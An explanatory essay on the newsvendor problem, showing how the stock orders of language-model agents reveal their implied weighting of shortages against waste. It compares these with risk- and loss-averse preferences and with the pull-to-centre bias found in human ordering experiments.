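# Model updates and the attitude to risk of AI agents that order stock

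## The newsvendor problem and what an order reveals

A few shops now leave the ordering of stock to an agent, a program in which a large language model reads the sales figures and decides how much to buy. The model may change every few months. Suppose a bakery in Zurich has an agent that orders sandwiches each evening for the next day, with instructions to run the counter at a profit. The owner switches the agent to a newer model without changing the instructions, and orders for the best-selling sandwich rise from an average of 180 to 210. The newer model may be better at forecasting demand or at arithmetic. It may also give different weights to running out of sandwiches and throwing some away, in which case the bakery has a new stock policy that nobody there chose. The newsvendor problem is a standard tool in operations research for inferring those weights from an order.

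A language-model agent works in a loop. The model receives text, including its standing instructions (the system prompt), recent sales and the stock list, and writes text in reply. A surrounding program turns some of those replies into actions, such as an e-mail to a wholesaler, and feeds the results back as more text. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent that ran a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The part of its system prompt quoted in Willison's *Project Vend* told it to generate profits by stocking popular products, warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and told it not to order far more than the machine and the storeroom could hold. Andon Labs, the startup that helped to run the shop, later opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. According to AP's *The barista is human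 but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026), the team told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and work out the details itself. Mona orders bread every day, though the stakes are small, as Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. The published parts of both sets of instructions don't specify how much a missed sale or a stale loaf costs, so the model has to decide how to trade one off against the other.

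A developer can replace the model just by changing the model name that the program calls. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, it advised developers simply to use the new name. The prompt, the tools and the sales records can all stay the same, while a different trained network turns them into orders. "Model update" here means any change in the model that serves an agent, whether or not its name changes. Unlike the bakery's update, real ones seldom change only the model. The San Francisco shop's profits improved as it went from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.0 and then to 4.5, but over the same period Anthropic also rewrote the instructions, added tools and put a second agent over the first as its manager, so the shop's accounts can't show the effect of the model alone.

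### The best order for one day

A newsvendor buys papers in the morning, before knowing how many people will want one. Buying too few means turning customers away, and buying too many leaves papers that are waste by evening. Francis Edgeworth solved an early version of the problem in 1888 for a bank deciding how much cash to keep against withdrawals, and the modern form goes back to a 1951 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak. Sandwich shops face the same problem, as do fashion retailers who order a season ahead. The model does not fit goods that keep, because today's leftovers become part of tomorrow's supply.

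The selling price is p, each unit costs c, and the order is q units. Unsold units are worthless, and there is no second delivery. Demand D is uncertain, and F(q) is the probability that D is q or less, so that the order covers it.

The best order comes from asking whether to add one more unit to an order of q. The extra unit sells only if demand exceeds q. That happens with probability 1 − F(q), and the shop then gains p − c. With probability F(q) the unit stays on the shelf and the shop loses c. The expected gain from the extra unit is therefore

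(1 − F(q))(p − c) − F(q)c = (p − c) − pF(q).

For a tiny order F(q) is close to zero, and the extra unit is worth nearly its full margin. As the order grows, F(q) rises and the expected gain shrinks until it reaches zero. Past that point each further unit loses money on average. So the order that maximises expected profit, q∗, satisfies

F(q∗) = (p − c)/p.

The right-hand side is the critical fractile. If it is 0.9, the shop should order enough to cover demand on nine days in ten and accept running out on the remaining day. The derivation assumes a risk-neutral shop, which maximizes average profit regardless of how much profits vary.

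Prices enter only through two costs, and the general formula uses these directly. The underage cost, Cu, is the profit lost per unit short; the overage cost, Co, is the money lost per unit left over. Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla (2008), in *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model*, give the condition as

F(q∗) = Cu/(Cu + Co).

In the bakery Cu is p − c and Co is c, which gives the first formula again. If a pig farmer paid s for each old sandwich, Co would fall to c − s and the best order would rise. Rudi and Drake (2014), in *Observation Bias*, write the shop's profit as (p − c)D, the profit of a shop that knew demand in advance, minus a mismatch cost. The order affects only the mismatch cost, which is Cu for every unit short or Co for every unit over.

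*Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (Schweitzer and Cachon, 2000) gives the standard numerical example, and several later experiments reuse its prices. A product sells for 12 francs. Demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300, so F(q) = q/300. In the high-margin version, a unit costs 3 francs, the critical fractile is (12 − 3)/12 = 0.75, and the best order is 225. In the low-margin version, a unit costs 9 francs, the critical fractile is 0.25, and the best order is 75.

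The high-margin product illustrates the marginal argument. Its 225th unit sells with probability 76/300 and so brings in 3.04 francs on average, just above its cost of 3 francs. The 226th sells with probability one quarter and brings in 3 francs on average, so it adds nothing to expected profit. Average demand is about 150 in both versions, so a risk-neutral shop orders well above average demand when margins are high and well below it when they are low.

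### From an order back to a ratio of costs

The formula takes costs and gives an order. Run the other way, it takes an order and gives the costs at which that order would have been right. Any order q covers demand with probability F(q), and this is its implied fractile. Setting it equal to Cu/(Cu + Co) and rearranging gives

Cu/Co = F(q)/(1 − F(q)).

Suppose an agent orders 200 of the high-margin product. The implied fractile is 200/300, or 0.67, so the order would be optimal if a missed sale cost 0.67/0.33 = 2 times as much as a leftover. A missed sale actually costs 9 francs and a leftover 3, so the true ratio is 3. The agent has ordered as though shortages mattered a third less than they do, relative to waste. We can infer only the ratio from the order, not the two costs separately. An agent that treats a missed sale as costing 6 francs instead of 9 orders 200, and so does an agent that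 treats a leftover as costing 4.50 francs instead of 3.

Ordering 200 instead of 225 lowers expected profit from 1,017 francs to 1,004, or just over one per cent. (Schweitzer and Cachon print 675 francs for the best order, but their stated prices and demand do not yield that figure.) A sizeable change in the implied ratio can therefore have almost no effect on expected profit, which is a good reason to look at the orders themselves.

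Economists were inferring costs from behaviour long before language models existed. Olivares and colleagues did it for a hospital that had to reserve operating-room time for heart surgery without knowing how long each operation would last. Reserving too much leaves an expensive room idle, and reserving too little makes the schedule overrun and keeps staff late. From the reservations they inferred that the hospital put more weight on idle rooms than on overruns. They also give a crude version of the method that needs no model of demand, which uses the share of occasions on which the decision maker ended up with too much as the implied fractile. A bakery with leftovers on two days in three would have an implied ratio of shortage cost to leftover cost of about 2. They warn against relying on this version because it provides no test of statistical significance. It also pools quiet days with busy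 ones, although a competent buyer would have ordered differently for each, and it treats the cost ratio as constant when margins may vary by product or month.

### Level and responsiveness

An order of 200 for the high-margin product is 25 too low, but identifying the kind of mistake also requires the agent's order for the low-margin product. If the agent orders 50 of the low-margin product, it has ordered 25 too few both times, which looks like a general reluctance to hold stock. If it orders 100, which is 25 too many, it seems to have adjusted too little to the difference in margin, without leaning towards shortage or surplus.

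The two versions of the standard example make a good pair, since their critical fractiles, 0.75 and 0.25, lie equally far from one half. Rudi and Drake point out that the expected mismatch costs in the two cases are mirror images of each other around average demand. Call the high-margin order q₁ and the low-margin order q₂, with critical fractiles k₁ and k₂. Two numbers then summarise the pair:

level = (F(q₁) + F(q₂))/2 − 0.5

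responsiveness = (F(q₁) − F(q₂))/(k₁ − k₂)

Level is zero for a risk-neutral optimiser, negative for an agent that orders too little overall and positive for one that orders too much. Responsiveness is one for a risk-neutral optimiser and zero for an agent that ignores the costs. Older studies use similar measures, but the names can be misleading. Rudi and Drake use "level" to mean the average quantity ordered, in units. Schweitzer and Cachon compute an adjustment score, which is how far the decision maker moves from average demand towards the best order, as a fraction of the full distance. With uniform demand, responsiveness is the average of the two adjustment scores.

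The bakery's agent now has both tasks. Under the old model, it orders 180 of the high-margin sandwich and 60 of the low-margin one, so the implied fractiles are 180/300 = 0.60 and 60/300 = 0.20. Their average is 0.40, so the level is −0.10. Their difference is 0.40, compared with 0.50 for the critical fractiles, so responsiveness is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. Under the new model, the agent orders 210 and 90.

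| Agent | High-margin order | Low-margin order | Implied fractiles | Level | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral optimiser | 225 | 75 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Bakery agent, old model | 180 | 60 | 0.60 and 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.8 |
| Bakery agent, new model | 210 | 90 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Agent that always orders 150 | 150 | 150 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The update changed the level by 0.10 and did not change responsiveness. A new model that put more weight on shortages at both margins could produce this pattern. Judged by level alone, the new model would look perfect, but so would an agent that orders 150 whatever the costs, which is why responsiveness has to be reported with the level.

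### What has to be true of the agent

These numbers describe a preference only if the agent knows how demand varies, can work out the best order from that knowledge, and is aiming for profit. If any one of these conditions fails, its effect on the orders looks like a preference for shortage or waste.

Real shops are least likely to meet the condition that demand is known. Schweitzer and Cachon assume it is, because a firm with a long history of similar products has a fair idea of the distribution. If the bakery's agent believed that demand ran from 1 to 267 instead of 300, then 200 would be its correct order for the high-margin sandwich, and the "implied" dislike of leftovers would be a forecasting error. Similarly, a forecast that moved up by 30 sandwiches would account for everything the new model did in the table. Shops make such errors easily because they usually see sales and not demand.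 When the sandwiches run out at noon, the till records how many were sold but not how many people left without one. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) studies how well a firm can order when its records omit this unmet demand and the cost of each shortage and leftover is known.

Telling people the true distribution does not fully solve the problem. Rudi and Drake gave 269 Norwegian students the correct distribution (a bell curve with mean 1,000 and standard deviation 400) and had them order for fifty rounds at the standard prices. After each round, some students learned the full demand and the others learned only what they had sold. Those who saw full demand ordered an average of 1,081 units of the high-margin product and 837 of the low-margin one, while those who saw only sales ordered 964 and 690. The fractiles implied by these averages give a level of about −0.04 for the first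 group and −0.16 for the second, with nearly the same responsiveness (0.48 and 0.49). Although costs and true demand were identical, changing what the students could see moved the level by more than the bakery's change of model did, so anyone comparing two models should show both the same information.

The second condition, calculation, can fail even though the formula is only one line long, because a language model reaches its order by writing text. In *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for inventory agents, the model reads a description of the task and a record of earlier rounds, then gives its order as a number somewhere in a written answer. A model can state the right rule in that answer and still order a different quantity. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) found in *Large Language Newsvendor* that GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small LLaMA model, all now old, kept missing the best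 order even when they were given the formula.

Memory failures can also distort an agent's orders. Mona, the café's agent, orders far too much bread on some days and on others misses the bakeries' deadline, so the baristas have to take sandwiches off the menu. A member of staff at Andon Labs told AP that the likely cause was the limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. When an old order drops out of the window, the agent has no record of having placed it. If so, fractiles implied by the café's bread orders would reflect these memory failures rather than the agent's attitude to risk.

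The last condition is that the agent pursues the stated goal with the stated costs. An agent told only to make a profit might reasonably count the future sales lost when a customer finds no sandwich and never comes back. That raises the underage cost above p − c, so the agent is right to order more. Risk aversion or a dislike of waste would lower the order. Olivares and colleagues describe two ways to treat the part of a decision that the known costs do not explain. In one, the decision maker is optimising, but over private costs that the observer cannot see. In the other, the costs are as the observer believes, but the decision maker has a "trembling hand": each order misses the best one at random, and the average is right. The second possibility is easy to check for an agent, because the owner can give it the identical task a hundred times. Averaging those orders largely cancels random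 misses but leaves the effect of a private cost.

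## Risk aversion, loss aversion and dislike of shortages or waste

Averaging repeated orders can show that an agent has a private cost, but not where the cost comes from. The bakery's old model ordered 180 of the high-margin sandwich and 60 of the low-margin one, when the best orders were 225 and 75. A buyer who fears bad days or hates throwing food away might order those quantities. Economists have worked out how each preference changes an order. The examples below keep the standard prices (a selling price of 12 francs and a unit cost of 3 or 9) and treat demand as uniform between 0 and 300.

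### Risk aversion

A risk-averse buyer accepts a lower average profit in return for less variation in profit. Expected utility theory represents this with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each amount of money. The buyer chooses the order with the highest average u. For a risk-averse buyer, u is concave: it flattens as money increases, so an extra franc raises u more when profit is low than when it is high.

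Consider again whether to add one more unit to an order of q. If demand exceeds q, the unit earns p − c on a day when the shop has sold everything and profit is as high as that order allows. If demand falls short, the unit loses c on a day when profit is already lower. Let R be the average weight of a franc on days with leftovers, divided by its weight on a sell-out day. The best order then satisfies

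(1 − F(q))(p − c) = F(q) × c × R.

When R = 1, this is the risk-neutral condition. A concave u makes R larger than 1, which lowers the order at every margin, as a higher overage cost would. Schweitzer and Cachon credit this result to *The Risk-Averse (and Prudent) Newsboy* (Eeckhoudt, Gollier and Schlesinger, 1995).

A common choice of utility function is u(w) = −e^(−aw), where w is money and a sets the strength of the aversion. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the buyer's attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on how much money the buyer already has. If a is 0.0005 per franc, a coin toss to win or lose 1,000 francs has a certainty equivalent of −240 francs, meaning the buyer would pay 240 francs to avoid it. This buyer orders 186 of the high-margin product and 64 of the low-margin one. The level is −0.08, as expected, but responsiveness also drops, to 0.81.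 The high-margin order is larger and puts more revenue at risk, so risk aversion reduces it more. Responsiveness below one therefore doesn't prove that an agent has neglected the costs.

Risk aversion can even make a buyer order less when the selling price rises. *Would a risk averse newsvendor order less at a higher selling price* (Wang, Webster and Suresh, 2009) shows that this happens above some threshold price. The buyer above, paying 3 francs a unit, orders 186 at a selling price of 12 francs, 192 at 24 francs and only 163 at 48 francs. A risk-neutral shop would order 281 at 48 francs. At that price, profit differs so much between a slow day and a busy one that the buyer prefers a smaller order with steadier sales. Someone who saw only the last two orders might conclude that the agent had misread the prices.

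Another way to model caution is to ignore the best days altogether. Conditional value-at-risk, the measure used in *Beyond Expected Profit* (2026), averages the result over only the worst share of outcomes. Suppose an agent maximises its average profit over the worst 80 per cent of days. For a given order, profit never falls as demand rises, so these are the 80 per cent of days with the lowest demand. Among them, the chance that demand is q or less is F(q)/0.8, and the ordinary formula applies to that chance:

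F(q) = 0.8 × (p − c)/p.

The implied fractiles are 0.60 and 0.20, which give orders of 180 and 60, the same as the bakery's old model. A mean-variance buyer, who subtracts a penalty for the variance of profit from expected profit, also orders less than the risk-neutral quantity, because a larger order makes profit vary more.

All of this assumes that the buyer knows the demand distribution. *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025) covers a risk-averse buyer who doesn't fully know the distribution and also guards against that uncertainty. When stock is cheap relative to its selling price, such a buyer may rationally order more as they become more risk-averse. A low order is therefore much better evidence of caution when the agent has been told how demand varies.

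### Disliking waste or shortages

Some buyers care about leftovers or missed sales in themselves. Schweitzer and Cachon model waste aversion as an extra penalty for every unit left over, on top of the money lost. They have in mind people who finish a meal they no longer want so as not to seem wasteful. Stockout aversion is an extra penalty for every unit of demand the shop can't meet, perhaps because a customer leaves annoyed. If t is the penalty per leftover and m the penalty per missed sale, these simply add to the overage and underage costs, and the best order satisfies

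F(q) = (p − c + m)/(p + m + t).

Waste aversion lowers the order at every margin, and stockout aversion raises it. A penalty of 3 francs per leftover gives fractiles of 9/15 and 3/15, or orders of 180 and 60, which are again the old model's orders. The same penalty per missed sale gives orders of 240 and 120, with a level of +0.10 and the same responsiveness of 0.8.

Splitting the 3 francs equally, with 1.50 for waste and 1.50 for shortages, gives orders of 210 and 90, the same as the bakery's new model. The update can therefore be described as turning half of the agent's dislike of waste into a dislike of shortages. Together, the two penalties don't shift the overall level of the orders, but they still pull both orders towards average demand. This is a mild form of pull to centre, the pattern of ordering too little of high-margin goods and too much of low-margin ones. Schweitzer and Cachon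 have a separate name for a dislike of ordering either more or less than demand, a preference for reducing "ex-post inventory error". They also concede that a mixture of risk aversion and stockout aversion could produce the pattern, if risk aversion dominates at high margins and stockout aversion dominates at low ones.

The opposite of stockout aversion is undervaluing lost sales. An agent that counts each franc of missed profit as two thirds of a franc, but counts money spent on stock in full, would order 200 and 55. Its level would be −0.08, like the risk-averse buyer's, but its responsiveness would be 0.97.

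### Telling a preference from a cost

Three quite different agents would now place the bakery's old orders. One looks only at the worst 80 per cent of days, another dislikes each leftover by an extra 3 francs, and the third pays a real disposal charge of 3 francs per sandwich that the observer doesn't know about. Testing more margins would not separate them. The waste-averse fractile can be rewritten as

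(p − c)/(p + t) = p/(p + t) × (p − c)/p,

and with p = 12 and t = 3 the first factor is 0.8. The orders are therefore identical for every unit cost and every demand distribution, provided that the selling price stays at 12 francs.

Changing the stakes helps a little to tell these attitudes apart. Suppose every price doubles, so that the high-margin sandwich sells for 24 francs and costs 6. A risk-neutral shop still orders 225. The agent with a fixed 3-franc dislike of leftovers raises its order from 180 to 200, because 3 francs is now smaller relative to the prices. The agent that considers only the worst 80 per cent of days still orders 180. The buyer with constant absolute risk aversion cuts its order from 186 to 153, because more money is at risk.

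But the observer had to assume that the agent's dislike of waste is equivalent to a fixed sum in francs per sandwich. If the agent instead treats a wasted sandwich as costing an extra quarter of its selling price, the penalty doubles when prices double, and the agent orders 180 again. An observer can always find some set of private costs that fits the orders. Identifying an attitude to risk therefore requires evidence other than stock orders, such as choices between simple gambles that involve no waste or shortages. The distinction matters to the bakery because a general caution about money could also affect the agent's pricing or its choice of suppliers, while a dislike of stale sandwiches probably would not.

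### Loss aversion with zero as the reference point

Loss aversion is a dislike of outcomes below some reference point, over and above what they cost. In the simplest version the reference point is zero profit, gains count at face value, and the agent multiplies each loss by a factor λ greater than 1. With an order of q, the shop breaks even when it sells cq/p units. If demand is lower than that, the day ends in a loss, and one more unsold unit makes the loss worse by c, which the agent counts as λc. The best order satisfies

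(p − c) − pF(q) − (λ − 1)cF(cq/p) = 0.

The first two terms are the risk-neutral gain from one more unit. The third is the extra weight on days that end in the red, and it always lowers the order. With uniform demand from 0 to 300 and λ = 2, so that losses count double, the equation becomes

q = 300(p − c)/(p + c²/p).

At a unit cost of 3 francs this gives 2,700/12.75, or about 212, instead of 225. At 9 francs it gives 900/18.75, or 48, instead of 75. The low-margin order falls by twice as much because each additional unsold unit on a losing day costs the shop three times as much. The chance of a losing day is the same for both risk-neutral orders, since the shop must sell about 56 units to break even on either. The implied fractiles are about 0.71 and 0.16, so the level is −0.07 and responsiveness is 1.09. This agent orders too little overall and responds slightly too strongly to the difference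 in margin.

Herweg (2012), in *The Expectation-Based Loss-Averse Newsvendor*, summarises Wang and Webster's (2009) finding that a loss-averse newsvendor orders less than the profit-maximising quantity when the shortage cost is low, but more when it is high. If every turned-away customer costs the shop money, a very busy day can also end in a loss, and a larger order protects against that.

Herweg's own model uses a different reference point. The newsvendor compares the day's profit with all the profits that the order could have brought, weighted by their probabilities, and is disappointed by any shortfall in profit. Without a shortage cost, this also lowers the order. If each franc of disappointment counts as much as a franc of profit, which is the most the model allows, the newsvendor orders 150 and 40 in the standard task, giving a level of −0.18 and responsiveness of 0.73. Both numbers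 differ considerably from those in the previous example, even though each agent is loss averse in a reasonable sense of the term.

### The dispute over prospect theory

In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people are loss averse. They are also risk averse about gains and risk seeking about losses, both measured from a reference point. A newsvendor with these preferences orders less than the risk-neutral quantity if every possible profit counts as a gain, and more if every possible profit counts as a loss. When both gains and losses are possible, the order can be above or below that quantity, so the theory might account for the pull to centre that experimenters keep finding in people.

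Schweitzer and Cachon took zero as the natural reference point and tested prospect theory with a task in which nobody could lose money. With only gains possible, the theory predicted orders that were too low at both margins, but people still ordered too much of the low-margin product. Nagarajan and Shechter (2014), in *Prospect Theory and the Newsvendor Problem*, concluded more generally that prospect theory cannot explain the consistent experimental findings. Uppari and Hasija (2019), in *Modeling Newsvendor Behavior*, report that Nagarajan and Shechter also allowed for the theory's distorted weighting of probabilities, and that this made no difference.

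Long and Nasiry (2015), in *Prospect Theory Explains Newsvendor Behavior*, argue that prospect theory had failed to explain pull to centre because the reference point was set at zero profit. In their model, each order has its own reference point, a weighted average of the highest and lowest profits it could bring. An order of 225 at a unit cost of 3 francs can earn at most 2,025 francs and lose at most 675, so equal weights put the reference point at 675 francs. With suitable weights, the model produces pull to centre. Zhao and Geng, in *A Note on "Prospect Theory and the Newsvendor Problem"*, likewise object that Nagarajan and Shechter tested only a special case of the theory.

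Uppari and Hasija agree that the reference point is crucial, but they criticise Long and Nasiry's choice as arbitrary. They also point out that profit and the reference point both include the cost of the order, so it cancels out when the two are compared. An agent that cared only about these gains and losses would therefore ignore the unit cost. With losses counted double and a weight of one third on the highest profit, it would order 180 units under their formula, even if the product cost as much as it sold for. Giving some weight to expected profit makes the order depend on cost again, but the agent would still order some of a product with no margin.

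If the agent measures its profit against the worst that any order could bring, every outcome is a gain and it orders too little at every margin, whereas if it measures against the best conceivable profit, every outcome is a loss and it orders too much. Of the reference points compared, the one that best fitted two sets of human data was the profit the buyer would have made that same day by ordering average demand. It cut prediction error by 5 to 31 per cent relative to the competing models.

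With that reference point, raising the high-margin order above 150 in the standard task brings more profit on busy days and less on quiet ones, and a loss-averse buyer gives the quiet days extra weight. Lowering the low-margin order below 150 does the opposite, so the busy days get the extra weight. If shortfalls in profit count double, the high-margin order is 185 and the low-margin order is 115, so the level is zero and responsiveness is 0.47. If they count triple, the buyer stays at 150 for any unit cost from 3 to 9 francs and moves away from it only outside that range.

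Prospect theory can produce pull to centre with some reference points, but Nagarajan and Shechter were right that it cannot when the reference point is zero. If the reference point can be chosen freely, the theory can predict orders that are too low, too high or too close to the centre. Knowing that an agent is "loss averse" therefore helps very little in predicting its orders unless we also know what it counts as a loss.

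### Adding a constant to demand

The task in which nobody could lose money was the standard one with 900 added to every possible demand, so that demand ran from 901 to 1,200. Even someone who ordered 1,200 units of the low-margin product and met the lowest demand would come out 12 francs ahead. In general, let π(q, d) be the profit from an order of q when demand turns out to be d. Adding k to both gives

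π(q + k, d + k) = π(q, d) + k(p − c).

The shop sells k more units for certain and earns the margin on each, while the uncertainty stays the same. A risk-neutral shop that ordered 225 units of the high-margin product now orders 1,125. Its profit used to range from a loss of 663 francs to a gain of 2,025, and now ranges from 7,437 to 10,125. The gap between the best and worst day is 2,688 francs in both cases.

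The shifted task eliminates overall losses but not financial risk, although Liu and colleagues, who gave it to language models, call it a "risk-neutral environment" and write that it eliminates financial risk. Unsold units still cost money, so a risk-averse agent still has a reason to order fewer. If risk aversion is constant, the shift does not weaken that reason. With u(w) = −e^(−aw), adding a fixed sum to every profit multiplies all utilities by the same positive number and leaves their ranking unchanged. The agent that ordered 186 and 64 before the shift orders 1,086 and 964 after it, 900 more of each. The agent that looks at the worst 80 per cent of days, the mean-variance buyer, and any agent with a fixed penalty for each leftover unit or missed sale also order 900 more of each.

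If risk aversion falls as wealth rises, the shift changes the orders. *Risk Aversion in Inventory Management* (Chen, Sim and colleagues, 2007) shows the same division in a model with many periods, where ordering rules do not depend on wealth under exponential utility but do under concave utility in general. For example, a shop with 1,000 francs in hand and logarithmic utility, a standard case of falling aversion, orders 177 and 55 in the original task. The guaranteed income from the shift makes it less risk-averse, and it orders 1,117 and 969, just below the risk-neutral 1,125 and 975.

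The shift has the clearest effect on agents that are loss averse with a reference point of zero. If such an agent simply counts losses double, its orders go from 212 and 48 to exactly 1,125 and 975, because it can no longer make a loss. If it is also risk averse about gains, as in full prospect theory, its orders stay somewhat below those quantities. The other reference points discussed above rise with the guaranteed profit, so agents that use them order exactly 900 more and keep their bias. If an agent's bias remains after the shift, a simple aversion to making a loss did not cause it, but risk aversion and most forms of loss aversion are still possible causes.

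Liu and colleagues put the formula for the best order in the prompt for their shifted task but not in their baseline prompt. The fair comparison for the shifted task is therefore their second experiment, which combined the formula with the original demand range. Percentage errors can also be misleading, because an order that is 25 units short has the same implied fractile before and after the shift but misses the best order by 11 per cent before it and 2 per cent afterwards.

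The table gives the orders for each preference at the strengths used above. The signs hold more generally than the sizes, which depend on the strength of the preference.

| Preference | High- and low-margin orders | Level | Responsiveness | Orders after adding 900 to demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutrality | 225 and 75 | 0 | 1 | Exactly 900 more |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | 186 and 64 | −0.08 | 0.81 | Exactly 900 more |
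| Only the worst 80 per cent of days count | 180 and 60 | −0.10 | 0.80 | Exactly 900 more |
| Risk aversion that fades with wealth | 177 and 55 | −0.11 | 0.81 | 1,117 and 969: bias shrinks |
| Waste aversion, 3 francs per leftover | 180 and 60 | −0.10 | 0.80 | Exactly 900 more |
| Stockout aversion, 3 francs per missed sale | 240 and 120 | +0.10 | 0.80 | Exactly 900 more |
| Equal dislike of both, 1.50 francs each | 210 and 90 | 0 | 0.80 | Exactly 900 more |
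| Missed profit counted at two thirds | 200 and 55 | −0.08 | 0.97 | Exactly 900 more |
| Loss aversion, measured from zero profit | 212 and 48 | −0.07 | 1.09 | 1,125 and 975: bias disappears |
| Loss aversion, measured from expected profits | 150 and 40 | −0.18 | 0.73 | Exactly 900 more |
| Loss aversion, measured from ordering average demand | 185 and 115 | 0 | 0.47 | Exactly 900 more |

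## Pull to centre in human ordering experiments

Risk aversion, waste aversion and loss aversion measured from zero all lower both the high-margin and low-margin orders, but people in experiments order differently. Schweitzer and Cachon had 34 MBA students at Duke University order "wodgets" on a computer for 30 rounds, 15 at each of the two standard margins. The program told them the standard demand distribution and, for any order they tried out, showed the full distribution of profit and the chance of selling out. After each round, the students saw the actual demand. One student, picked at random, received their winnings in real dollars.

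A computer error spoiled one student's data. The other 33 ordered an average of 177 units of the high-margin product, when 225 was best, and 134 of the low-margin product, when 75 was best. Those averages imply fractiles of 0.59 and 0.45, so the level is 0.02 and responsiveness is 0.28. As a group, the students hardly leaned towards shortage or surplus, but they made little more than a quarter of the best adjustment for the difference in cost. At the standard prices, ordering 177 units of the high-margin product loses about 5 per cent of the best expected profit, and ordering 134 of the low-margin product loses about 60 per cent.

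Neither risk aversion nor simple loss aversion can produce this pair of orders. The risk-averse buyer who ordered 186 of the high-margin product ordered 64 of the low-margin one. If that buyer were cautious enough to order only 177 of the high-margin product, the low-margin order would fall below 64 too. The buyer who counted losses double ordered 48 of the low-margin product. But 29 of the 33 students ordered more than 75 in their first low-margin round.

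Schweitzer and Cachon's second experiment included the task with 900 added to demand, so that nobody could lose money. Of the 44 students, who had all taken a two-hour class on the newsvendor problem the year before, 20 had the usual demand and 24 had the higher demand. The higher-demand group ordered 1,093 units of the high-margin product and 1,022 of the low-margin one, when the best orders were 1,125 and 975. If fear of losing money had been reducing the low-margin order, that order should have risen by more than the 900 added to demand. After subtracting the 900, it was 122, compared with 142 in the group that could lose money. The groups were small and made up of different people, so chance may account for some of the gap, but simple loss aversion predicts a difference in the opposite direction.

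Other experiments have found the same basic result. *Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"* (Davis and Flicker, 2023) describes a 2021 repeat of the first experiment with 40 students at Cornell and 40 at the University of Texas at Dallas. Both groups ordered too little of the high-margin product and too much of the low-margin one. Davis and Flicker also cite studies that found the same pattern in first-year undergraduates, professional purchasing managers and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. The standard errors they give for the original study imply that its level of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.015, or somewhat more if the students who ordered a lot of one product also ordered a lot of the other, so the true level could easily be zero.

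Zhang and Siemsen (2019), in *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments*, pooled 24 papers and found that average orders lie very consistently between average demand and the best order. The margin with the stronger pull varies between experiments. Schweitzer and Cachon's students moved 36 per cent of the way from average demand to the best order at the high margin and 21 per cent at the low one. Brokesova, Deck and Peliova (2022), in *Pull-to-center is not just for newsvendors*, found the reverse, with 16 per cent at the high margin and 29 per cent at the low one, among 52 students at the University of Alabama who each ordered at a single margin for 100 rounds. Zhang and Siemsen could predict the asymmetry from how likely losses were, how the instructions presented the cost of a shortage, and whether subjects had a decision-support tool. They attributed it more to the design of the experiment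 than to human nature. A level a few hundredths above or below zero may therefore reflect the layout of the task more than anybody's preferences.

| Experiment | High-margin order | Low-margin order | Level | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schweitzer and Cachon, first experiment | 176.7 | 134.1 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Second experiment, demand 1 to 300 | 186.9 | 142.2 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Second experiment, demand 901 to 1,200 | 1,092.6 | 1,021.8 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
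| Davis and Flicker, Cornell | 196.3 | 131.3 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Davis and Flicker, Dallas | 177.5 | 134.5 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Brokesova and colleagues, demand 0 to 100 | 53.9 | 42.7 | −0.02 | 0.23 |

### Anchoring on average demand

Perhaps people start from a number that is easy to find, average demand, and then don't move far enough away from it. If μ is average demand and q∗ the best order, the order is

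q = μ + (1 − α)(q∗ − μ).

The buyer orders the best quantity when α is 0 and average demand when α is 1. If demand is uniform and α is the same at both margins, the level is zero and responsiveness is 1 − α. The average orders in Schweitzer and Cachon's experiment give an α of 0.64 for the high-margin product and 0.79 for the low-margin one.

The best evidence for anchoring comes from the first round, before the students had any feedback. Those who began with the high-margin product ordered 178 on average, and those who began with the low-margin one ordered 140. The anchor also moves with demand, as expected, since orders in the experiment without losses gathered around 1,050.

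The formula probably describes people who know which way to adjust their orders but not how far. Taken literally, it describes buyers who know q∗ well enough to move towards it, which is odd because they could simply order q∗. The Norwegian students in Rudi and Drake's experiment, whose responsiveness was about one half, had first heard a 90-minute lecture that covered which side of the mean to order on but left out the formula for q∗.

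Individual behaviour is a bigger problem for this explanation, because the formula fits the group average much better than it fits individual people. Brokesova and colleagues looked at each person's average across their ordering task and a pricing version of it (described below). Of 104 people, 66 fell between the centre and the best choice, four were statistically indistinguishable from the best choice, and three overshot it. The other 31 were on the wrong side of the centre, a result that no α between 0 and 1 can produce.

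### Chasing the last demand

Someone who chases demand moves the order part of the way towards whatever demand was last time:

q(t) = q(t−1) + β(d(t−1) − q(t−1)).

Here d is demand and β is the share of the gap that the buyer closes. When demand is independent from round to round, such a buyer's orders average μ whatever the margin, so pure chasing produces a complete pull to centre and a responsiveness of zero. Rudi and Drake quote a case that looks like chasing. American manufacturers made 95 million doses of flu vaccine for the 2002–2003 season, and 12 million went to waste. The next year they made 83 million, and there were widespread shortages.

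Schweitzer and Cachon's students kept the same order in 64 per cent of rounds, moved towards the last demand in 25 per cent and moved away from it in 11 per cent. Such counts can make buyers seem to chase demand even when their orders vary randomly around a fixed average. After an unusually high order, the next order will probably be lower, and the last demand was probably lower than that order too, so the buyer appears to follow demand. A plain correlation between the last demand and the current order avoids this problem. Using that test, Brokesova and colleagues classed 30 of their 52 newsvendors as demand chasers.

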